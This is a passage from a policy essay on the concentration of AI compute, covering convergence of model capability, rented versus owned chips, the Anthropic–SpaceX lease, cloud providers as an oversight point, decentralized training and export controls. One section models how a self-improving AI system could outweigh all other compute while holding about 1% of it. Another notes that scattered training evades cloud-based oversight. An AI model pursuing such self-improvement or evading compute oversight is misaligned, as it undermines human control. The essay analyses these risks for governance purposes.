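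The real-world data that Gundlach and colleagues collected are mixed. Cheap-to-run models had rapidly approached the best ones on a standard test, but when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They also acknowledge that their model may not apply to systems that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data. Such systems can learn skills that don't appear in human writing, so we can infer little about how capable they can become from the lower limit on text-prediction loss.

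All three revised the argument in 2026 with Fogelson and Brown, showing that convergence depends on how one measures performance. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, the meek developer eventually closes the gap. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. Most of the unlimited measures they examine rise faster.

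The same pair of models can look nearly equal or far apart. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and another on 0.1%. On a single step they succeed 99% and 99.9% of the time, a difference few users would notice. But if one mistake ruins the whole task, the longest task that each can complete half the time is

number of steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate

which is about 69 steps for the first model and 690 for the second. An engineer who checks the work every few steps could use either. Someone who wants to leave an AI system alone with a month-long project would find them very different.

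Converging scores also don't mean that the follower's delay behind the leader shrinks. With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer on a fixed budget follows the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed. After ten years, it would be where the leader had been four and a half years earlier, and the delay would keep growing. On a test with a maximum score, the delay eventually stops mattering because both models score near the top.

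The right measure depends on the danger. Some harms, such as guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon, need only a fixed level of skill. Once many developers can reach that level, the leader's advantage doesn't remove the threat, although it may help with defence. In contests between rivals, winning depends on being better than the opponent. Pilz and colleagues give trading and litigation as examples. If everyone had a superintelligent lawyer, as Zuckerberg imagines, the side with a slightly better one might still win most cases that were close on the merits.

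Advocates of dispersal can't rely on efficiency gains to produce a balance of power, because those gains may spread dangerous skills widely while leaving the richest developers ahead in direct competition.

### Experiments and copies

The meek-models argument compares individual models, but compute has other uses, including research. Epoch found that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which could save a great deal of compute by copying others, used more of it on experiments than on final training runs. A developer that can test more ideas will usually find more good ones, so physical compute also helps raise algorithmic efficiency.

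Some innovations also help large developers more than small ones. Epoch notes that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives a larger efficiency gain in larger training runs. Transformer-based language models, the laws relating scale to performance, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which both have abundant compute. Scarce compute can push a smaller laboratory to try bold ideas, since it has less to lose from a failed run, but Epoch sees no reason to expect such laboratories to innovate faster overall.

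Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model an organisation can run. Epoch found in 2025 that a model small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. But each person can run only one copy, or a few, while a large cloud company can run vast numbers. Extra copies help most when the work divides easily. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for security flaws at once, but they may not prove a difficult theorem a thousand times faster.

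Like Zuckerberg, Pilz and colleagues think that greater numbers could help defenders. The same advantage would serve a large developer that wanted to attack.

### When a system improves itself

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work, could change how much physical compute matters. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg concedes that a system improving its own efficiency might get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a small part of the world's hardware.

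The arithmetic is simple. If a system uses its chips k times as efficiently as everyone else and has a share s of the world's compute, it has more effective compute than all the others together when

k × s > 1 − s, or s > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

With k = 100, a share of just under 1% is enough. Each of the five leading developers already used more than that at the end of 2025.

This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's plan, which would commit most compute to people's own goals and only as much to self-improvement as developers need to stay competitive. Holding most of the chips would do little to protect people against a system that needed only 1% of them, unless their own agents soon received the same improvements. He also suggests that several laboratories might reach this stage at about the same time and check one another. That would depend on how evenly they progressed, and spreading chips among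 thousands of small owners would do little to keep the laboratories level.

He writes elsewhere in the essay that rivals copy innovations within months. If that remained true, a hundredfold advantage wouldn't last. But a company could keep its methods secret, and a system that was improving quickly might extend its lead in those months.

The hardware a system would need to reach that point depends on how improvements are found. If most must be tested in large experiments, chips will limit the pace, and the developers with the most chips will probably get there first. If an AI system can find them through reasoning and small tests, a modest cluster might be enough. Today's heavy spending on experiments favours the first possibility, though it reflects how human researchers work. In April 2026, Epoch thought that companies were getting a perhaps noticeable but not decisive benefit from using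 AI in their own research, and expected it to become more important within a few years. Companies with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers and pull further ahead, even if their share of the world's compute stayed the same.

### Talent, data, money and customers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of a company's own methods. They attribute 80–90% of frontier models' performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the models' large and growing compute. A company's methods matter more among smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result.

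Having a few times more compute than a rival doesn't reliably put a company in the lead. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet the models they released that November, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were level on Epoch AI's index. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly below GPT-5, although by Epoch's speculative estimates it took more than seven times as much compute to train. According to Epoch, xAI later agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, which suggests that a company can have plenty of chips while a rival has better uses for them.

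Talent is the most likely reason for such differences, but companies with more compute also have an advantage in attracting it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Access to chips also attracts researchers, who need them for their work. When recruiting for Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025, Zuckerberg promised "industry-leading levels of compute" as well as enormous pay.

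Data could become a stronger source of power if useful text ran short. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers might exhaust high-quality language data by 2026, and noted that whoever held a large private supply would then gain an advantage. Distillation partly offsets that advantage, because when a leader sells access to its model, competitors can train their own models on its outputs.

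Money is harder to separate from compute, since developers spend most of it on buying or renting chips. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Good models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute and then better models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it used the money to sign several large contracts for computing capacity. If a programme gave a small developer chips once but no continuing income, the developer would fall behind again within a few years.

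A company's customers can keep it powerful even after others have matched its models. Pilz and colleagues point to Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software. That may make switching harder, so customers may stay with Google even if a rival has as many chips and a model that is about as good.

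## Renting compute compared with owning it

OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers using chips owned almost entirely by other companies. If renting is enough for that, governments could spread compute by helping more people rent it, while leaving the hyperscalers' fleets intact. But a developer that rents compute can act as a check on its provider only if it can keep working during a dispute with that provider.

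A company that rents chips can do almost everything an owner can from day to day. It decides which models to train and how to split the chips between research and serving customers. But it can't sell the chips, keep them when the contract ends or stop their owner from switching them off.

### Anthropic as SpaceX's tenant

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. A SpaceX subsidiary, SpaceXAI, makes Grok, which competes directly with Anthropic's Claude. Three months earlier, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had accused Claude of biases that he called "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

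Both companies had practical reasons for the deal. Anthropic was so short of chips that paying customers ran into message caps and slowdowns at busy times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips ready to use, whereas a new data centre can take years to build. SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok because of mismatched chips and delays in the links to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

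Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips in Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, or about $5.27 per chip per hour, according to SpaceX's June prospectus as cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Many of the chips are faster than an H100, though. If the ones in Colossus 2 were Nvidia's GB200s, Anthropic was paying about $3 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that it paid about $1.95 in 2024. Rental prices generally had risen by about 30% in 2026, but Epoch AI thought Anthropic might still be paying a large premium.

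The two companies later enlarged the deal. Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock-market listing puts the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and the total at up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) explains that the total is a ceiling, because either company can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore have all its chips back by the end of June 2027.

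Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the deal's short term. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, but added that "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce (NDTV, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date*, 2026). Anthropic would have the most trouble finding other chips during such a shortage.

Much of Anthropic's planned replacement capacity would also come too late. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Anthropic has arranged $213.8 billion of capacity that either depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals or carries termination rights. Only $4.3 billion of that spending is expected before October 2027. Anthropic's firmer long-term commitments come to about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. At the full rate, its rent to SpaceX is about $37 billion a year, so losing SpaceX would leave a very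 large shortfall in capacity.

SpaceX would also lose a lot if the deal ended. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers, given the shortage, or use it for its own models. If so, a break would cost SpaceX some months of income, while Anthropic would have to turn customers away. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. It made that estimate when the deal was much smaller, and Anthropic could not move at all if nobody else had chips to rent.

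By mid-November, nobody had reported a notice from either side. So far SpaceX has chosen to rent its chips to Anthropic rather than use them itself, but it hasn't had to make that choice while badly needing them for a version of Grok.

### What a landlord can do

A landlord has several ways to put pressure on a tenant:

- It can raise the rent when a contract ends, or sooner if the contract allows.
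- It can serve itself first in a shortage. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.
- It can see how much compute the tenant orders, and use that knowledge to plan competing products.
- It can demand payment for capacity that the tenant doesn't use. Anthropic owes Google at least $111.1 billion by 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by 2036 on those terms, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports.
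- It can tie the lease to an investment or to exclusivity. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to put up to $25 billion more into Anthropic, which promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to InterCapital.
- It can suspend the service, whether for a breach of its terms or on a government's orders.

A cloud provider's equity stake in an AI company gives it less control than the size of the stake suggests. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon get non-voting shares in Anthropic. An exclusive contract is more restrictive, because the AI company can't rent compute elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, added Google and Amazon as suppliers only after Microsoft loosened its exclusive arrangement.

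A company that rents compute can also lose capacity because of its provider's legal problems. In July 2026, TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令* reported on a lawsuit that asked a court to shut down the gas turbines powering Colossus 2, on the grounds that SpaceX lacked the necessary permits. Anthropic could have lost capacity as a result, even though SpaceX was responsible for the permits.

### How tenants protect themselves

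A company that rents compute can reduce its risk of losing all of it by using several providers. Anthropic has contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has agreed to spend up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud providers, Nscale and Lambda. Suppose a company splits its work equally among four providers, each with an independent 10% chance of pulling out in a given year. It has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of losing at least one provider but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all four. With a single provider, it would have a 10% chance of losing everything. The assumption of independence is reasonable for commercial disputes, but it fails if all four providers are American and the US government orders them to stop serving the company.

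Spreading the work also requires software that runs on different chips. Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns jobs to Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD. That makes a threat from any one supplier less serious. Some suppliers also need Anthropic. Epoch's rough figures suggest Anthropic may have used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size for hardware that few other developers have learned to use.

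Long contracts protect a company that rents compute from suddenly losing access, but they also commit it to years of payments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $46 billion. If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would owe suppliers more than it earned, and they could ask for concessions in exchange for easier terms.

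Anthropic is now trying to depend less on its rivals. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity for $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will still be a tenant, but a landlord that doesn't sell AI models has no competing product to favour, and so lacks one of the strongest motives for imposing worse terms on a tenant.

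Most of these defences depend on the tenant's size. A university laboratory can't supply a third of a cloud company's revenue or spend years adapting its software to four kinds of chip. It can run an open model on common Nvidia hardware and change hosts when it has to, as long as another host has spare capacity. Without rules that force owners to offer fair access, renting is safest for tenants that are already powerful.

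### When providers cut customers off

Microsoft has withdrawn services from customers on at least three occasions since 2025, each time on a different authority. None of these customers was training frontier models, so the cases are better evidence of how a provider behaves under pressure than of what a frontier developer would lose if it were cut off.

The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. The Associated Press reported that he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft acknowledged Khan's disconnection but denied suspending services to the court itself. One person can replace an email account quickly, but the court took longer to respond. By that autumn, it was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

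In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required this. Microsoft restored the services about eight days after suspending them. Microsoft, an American company, had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer, presumably because it had too much business in Europe to risk a violation.

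In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, under its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported in August that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted, which suggests that a well-resourced customer with a few weeks' warning can leave before its provider cuts it off.

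A customer can also lose access to a model while keeping all its hardware. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, in 2026. That August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed November 12 as the date, giving 11 weeks' notice. SpaceX has one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips, but it can't use them to run models whose weights OpenAI keeps private. Cursor would have to use Grok, another developer's model or one with open weights. Owning chips protects a customer from losing rented compute, but a customer that relies on a supplier's model also needs a substitute for it, which is part of the reason open-source advocates want both.

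### Territory, provider and chip supplier

Governments that rely on foreign companies for compute face many of the same risks. Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Hawkins and Boxi Wu, in research at Oxford University, distinguish three levels of what they call compute sovereignty: where the data centre is, which country the provider comes from, and which country the chip supplier comes from. An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt with Nvidia chips is on German territory, but its provider and chip supplier are both American. If a German company took it over, only the chip supplier would still be American.

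Each level gives a government a different kind of power. A state can send police or a court order to a data centre on its own territory. It can also put pressure on a provider headquartered there, even if the machines are abroad, and that provider can cut off a customer remotely within minutes. Pressure through a chip supplier normally takes effect more slowly, because the supplier can refuse to sell new chips but those already installed keep running. If world compute triples each year, as it did in 2025, the share held by a country that receives no new chips will fall to a third of its former level after one year and a ninth after two.

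Many countries lack even the first level. The Oxford researchers' census of public cloud regions sorts countries into a "Compute North", with hardware good enough to develop AI, a "Compute South", with hardware suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with none. It leaves out private clusters and government machines. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) draws on the census to argue that the location of data can make a country look more independent than it is.

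The Nayara case suggests that this scheme should cover every country where a provider has business to lose, as well as the provider's nationality. The supplier's nationality is also an incomplete guide at the chip level, because Nvidia depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. On a strict definition, no country, including the United States, has complete compute sovereignty.

Other writers set a more attainable standard. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as operational control, meaning that a country can observe its systems and make and carry out decisions about them without relying too much on outsiders. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. A government in the middle of that range is in much the same position as Anthropic. The government can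 use several suppliers, sign long contracts and make itself a valuable customer, though a small country has less to offer than a company that spends billions of dollars a month.

National compute programmes can look more protective than they are. A government that pays an American company to build a data centre on its territory gains authority over the site, but the US government can still give orders to the company. If the host government bought and ran the machines itself, it would reduce that risk and leave the country dependent mainly on future supplies of chips.

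### Landlords as a safety check

People who worry about dangerous AI may be glad that a cloud provider can switch off the chips a customer rents. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies secure their customers' AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what large customers are doing and enforce the rules. They argue that a provider can often distinguish a large training run from inference, and estimate how much compute the run used, without reading the customer's data or code.

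From billing records alone, a cloud provider would know who had rented 10,000 H100s and for how long. At half their peak 8-bit speed, those chips would take about 28 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would allow for a training run. The provider could question the customer before the run began and cut off access if the answers were unsatisfactory.

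Some of the tenants' defences make this kind of oversight harder. If a developer splits its work among ten clouds, each provider sees only a tenth of it, so regulators would need to combine the providers' records. A developer's value as a customer also protects it from justified suspensions as well as unfair ones. SpaceX would hesitate to cut off Anthropic, the source of a third of its revenue, even if it suspected Anthropic of breaking a safety rule.

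Providers may also miss serious misuse. Microsoft, which had promised customers not to look at their data, acted against Unit 8200 only after journalists had published their findings. Counting computing operations would not have exposed the surveillance, since storing and searching phone calls doesn't resemble a frontier training run. Cloud oversight is better suited to enforcing limits on how much compute people use than to enforcing rules about what they do with a modest amount.

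Ownership removes even this imperfect check, because nobody can tell what a company, a town or a criminal group runs on its own cluster unless an inspector finds the machines. Smuggled chips in China are just as hard to monitor, whereas an American cloud company can refuse a Chinese firm that rents from it abroad. Expanding access through rental would let many more people use AI while somebody could still intervene. Spreading ownership would protect those people from arbitrary refusals, but it would also prevent justified refusals of dangerous users.

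Oversight through cloud providers would also affect frontier developers unevenly. Anthropic and OpenAI would need their providers' continuing consent, while Google could train its next model in its own data centres without outside approval. A safety regime that relied on cloud companies would need separate inspectors for the cloud companies themselves.

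## Ways of spreading compute and how far each reaches

Public research clusters, national programmes, smaller commercial clouds and networks of privately owned machines all spread compute, but on very different scales. The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents of AI compute running at the end of 2025, assuming buyers take three months to install new chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s was therefore about 0.06% of that total. Owning 1% would have taken 160,000 H100s, costing about $5 billion. If the total triples again within a year, as it did in 2025, the owner would have to buy another 320,000 to keep the same share.

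A small share can still be enough to train a strong model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes that frontier data centres achieve 30% of their chips' peak 8-bit speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take just over four months to perform the 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch speculatively attributes to GPT-5. But the owner would also need chips for experiments and for running the finished model.

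### Public clusters and national programmes

University clusters are much smaller than that. The first dedicated large run on Stanford's Marlowe cluster used 192 H100s, according to the university's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026). Those chips would take about 18 years to match GPT-5's training compute.

National research programmes pool more hardware. Garrido-Merchán lists the US National AI Research Resource and its European counterpart, EuroHPC, among the institutions that could hold compute in common. The American programme's planners asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. Even if they had spent all of it on H100s at the 2025 price, they would have got about 83,000, or 0.5% of the compute running at the end of 2025. The National Science Foundation began a smaller pilot in January 2024, relying partly on computing time that companies donated.

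Europe's plans are larger. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to help finance up to five AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 of the latest chips. If each chip equals 2.3 H100s, roughly the rating of Nvidia's B200, one gigafactory would have about a fifth of the compute that Anthropic was using in December 2025, and many tenants would have to share it. All five together would equal about 7% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. If the world total kept tripling each year, the same chips would be less than 1% of it two years later, so Europe would lose much of its share if construction were delayed.

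India has avoided waiting for new buildings by subsidising chips that private cloud companies already own or are buying. By May 2025 its IndiaAI Mission had lined up more than 34,000 chips of various makes for start-ups, researchers and public bodies to rent cheaply, though the cloud companies keep ownership of them. Those chips amount to about 0.2% of the compute running at the end of 2025, if each counts as one H100.

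Sovereign AI projects together are larger than these programmes, but companies appear to own most of the hardware. A state that rents it faces the same pressures as any other customer.

### Smaller commercial clouds

Private companies have spread ownership of compute further than governments have, probably mostly through neoclouds. These smaller cloud companies can grow quickly because they borrow against their chips and customer contracts and don't have to wait for a legislature to approve funding.

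That growth hasn't made ownership less concentrated. The share owned outside the five hyperscalers fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025. New owners also aren't always independent, as CoreWeave's reliance on Microsoft shows. Smaller clouds would do more to disperse compute if they sold to many independent customers, but those customers usually can't sign the long contracts that lenders prefer.

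### How scattered machines train one model

Pooling could spread control over training without anyone buying more chips. The obstacle is communication speed. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different data. After every step, they average the adjustments each copy needs, so the copies stay identical. Links inside a data centre are fast enough for this, but home internet connections are thousands of times slower.

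Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for up to several hundred steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives its change, Δ.
4. The sites exchange their changes and average them.
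5. Every site updates the original parameters by the same rule, θ_new = θ − α × average(Δ), and starts the next round.

The number α sets how far the model moves. If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the sites' models. The DiLoCo paper found that sites could train alone for 500 steps with only a small loss of performance, which cuts communication 500-fold.

The saving matters because models are so large. A model with 72 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. Sending it once takes 3.2 hours at 100 megabits per second, which Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* gives as roughly the median internet speed worldwide. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take more than 36 years if the sites exchanged everything after each step, but 27 days if they did so every 500 steps.

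Compression shortens the transfers further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. The site rounded each one to 2 bits and added 12 bits to record its position. This reduced the data to send from 144 gigabytes to about 2, which takes less than three minutes at 100 megabits per second. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to later rounds, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

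Scattering training across sites still makes it less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect on performance as cutting the training compute by a third. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one data centre to get the same result.

DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, and a gaming computer cannot hold one with 72 billion parameters. The start-up Pluralis therefore splits the model into stages. Each machine holds one stage, processes a piece of text and passes the intermediate results to the next machine. In Pluralis's 2026 run, the uncompressed results for a 4,096-token text would have come to 671 megabits and taken over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that each machine could send a hundredth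 as much data and the next could still reconstruct the results exactly.

### What the pooled runs have produced

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s at 14 approved sites. The sites trained for 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes synchronising. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the model got 32.7%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text, got 41.7%.

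Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, started from QwQ-32B, a model trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and a separate group of machines used the scores on those attempts to improve the model. This kind of training suits scattered hardware because a machine can work for a long time with a slightly outdated copy of the model. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They note that the training method rather than the scattered hardware may be at fault. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 on centralised hardware.

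Nous Research, another start-up, reports better results with Hermes 4.3, which nearly matches the company's earlier model of twice the size. Nous did the later stages of training entirely over its Psyche network, but it too started from a Chinese company's model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. In both cases, the pooled network improved a model that a large company had already trained.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that a pooled network can train a capable model from scratch. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and a blockchain-based system paid participants for useful work. At least 70 took part, with up to 20 contributing to any one update. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to synchronise, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. But each participant would have needed a connection of over 4 gigabits per second to download 19 others' updates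 in 70 seconds, far faster than a typical household has.

Covenant-72B got 67.1% on MMLU, slightly more than Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and K2 (65.5%), two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. It did worse than both at choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. After further training for conversation, it solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data differed, so these scores can't isolate the effect of distributing the training. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is competitive with a model that was nearly three years old.

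Pluralis lowered the entry requirement to a single graphics card. Between May 14 and June 23, 2026, it trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, using 330 outside machines, with about 60 connected at once. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. The researchers judged the model by its training loss, which ended at 2.41, because they wanted to match centralised training, not to build a leading model. The loss stayed slightly above that of a data-centre run that covered less than half as many steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not of compression.

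The network was also less independent than its open admission suggests. Pluralis's own machines handled the first and last stages, supplied at least 30% of the computing power and did all the averaging. The company's server controlled who could join. Half the outside machines had more than 500 gigabytes of main memory, so many were probably servers, not home computers. Pluralis's *What is Agora?* confirms that the company's runs include machines from major cloud providers.

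In computing power, the pooled networks are closer to a university cluster than to a national programme:

| Example | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis's 2026 network | 40 | 0.0003% |
| Stanford's first large run | 192 | 0.001% |
| Covenant-72B, 20 participants | 360 | 0.002% |
| IndiaAI Mission, May 2025 | 34,000 | 0.2% |
| One planned European gigafactory | 230,000 | 1.4% |

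Pluralis could have had more machines, since it admitted only 208 of 612 applicants. But even all 612 would have provided only as much compute as a few hundred H100s.

Later runs have more parameters, but that is a poor measure of scale because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text. Pluralis tested a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026, but on so little text that the run used about a sixth as much compute as the one in June. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces a distributed run at the scale of 100 billion parameters, but that size is little evidence of capability until it is clear how much text the model was trained on and how well it scores.

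People who pool their hardware don't always get the finished model either. Covenant AI published its model's weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Under Pluralis's design, no participant holds the complete model, which is meant to keep its value among the contributors. They can share the income, but none of them can leave with a copy of the model.

### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. By the rule above, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, still only about 1/140 of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. Pooled models seem to be weaker mainly because they use less compute, rather than because their training is spread across many places. Epoch puts INTELLECT-1 at about 98 on the index where GPT-5 scored 150, the same level as a centrally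 trained model that used a similar amount of compute.

Pooled runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that they can. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a third of GPT-5's estimated total. Kryś and colleagues warn that this comparison is loose, because simulating proteins, as Folding@home does, is very different from training a model.

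Bitcoin is a more hopeful precedent. Its network's hardware is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre. But Bitcoin miners earn money directly from the work, whereas somebody has to find customers for a pooled AI model. Epoch concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to stop pooled networks from reaching frontier scale, but that they probably won't gather enough chips this decade.

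The largest owners of compute can use the same methods. A frontier developer may want to spread a run over several sites because five gigawatts of power is hard to get in one place (Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). OpenAI and Google have already trained models across multiple data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible ten-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a version of DiLoCo that can use idle chips wherever they are and combine two generations of TPU in one run.

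These companies have private fibre links and large numbers of matching chips, so they lose less to compression and delays than a volunteer network does. Better methods therefore won't close the gap in compute, but they make it possible for small owners to train together. That might matter a great deal if the companies that now publish open models stopped doing so. Scattered training is also harder for regulators to oversee than training in one large data centre.

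### Export controls

Governments also limit how far compute can spread. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have capped most countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. Each country's cap would have been about 0.3% of the compute running at the end of 2025. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

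Supporters of controls want to keep powerful AI from hostile governments and to preserve a lead that could give American developers time for safety work. If fewer states had large-scale compute, any agreement would also need fewer parties. Low-communication training doesn't weaken this argument much because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, it changes how developers can use chips but not how many they need. They suggest that controls could also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of a chip's memory.

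The controls have probably reduced Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute, although nobody knows how much compute those companies would have bought without them. Kimi K2.5 nearly matches GPT-5, which suggests that the controls have had a smaller effect on individual models. A shortage of chips may limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run more than it limits how good their best model is.

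Opponents argue that controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. If Huawei and its suppliers succeed, American officials will no longer be able to slow China's progress by withholding chips. Controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are harder to monitor than chips sold openly. Countries outside the US-China rivalry may have to depend on American cloud companies because they can't import enough chips. China may also be less willing to sign a safety agreement if it sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back, and a halt without China would leave out the country with the second-largest stock of AI compute.

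How far compute spreads depends heavily on whether governments use export controls to refuse chip sales or to set conditions on them. Belfield proposes letting countries import chips if an international agency has certified their AI rules. Compute could then spread to more states while inspectors still knew where it was, but only if buyers trusted the United States and its allies to keep supplying states that complied.

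## Antitrust and structural separation for the owners of compute

A government that can't spread chips more widely can still limit what the chips' owners do with them. Under antitrust law, it can punish a company for abusing its market power or block a merger that would create such power. Industry regulation, like that for railways and telephone networks, sets rules in advance for every company in the industry.

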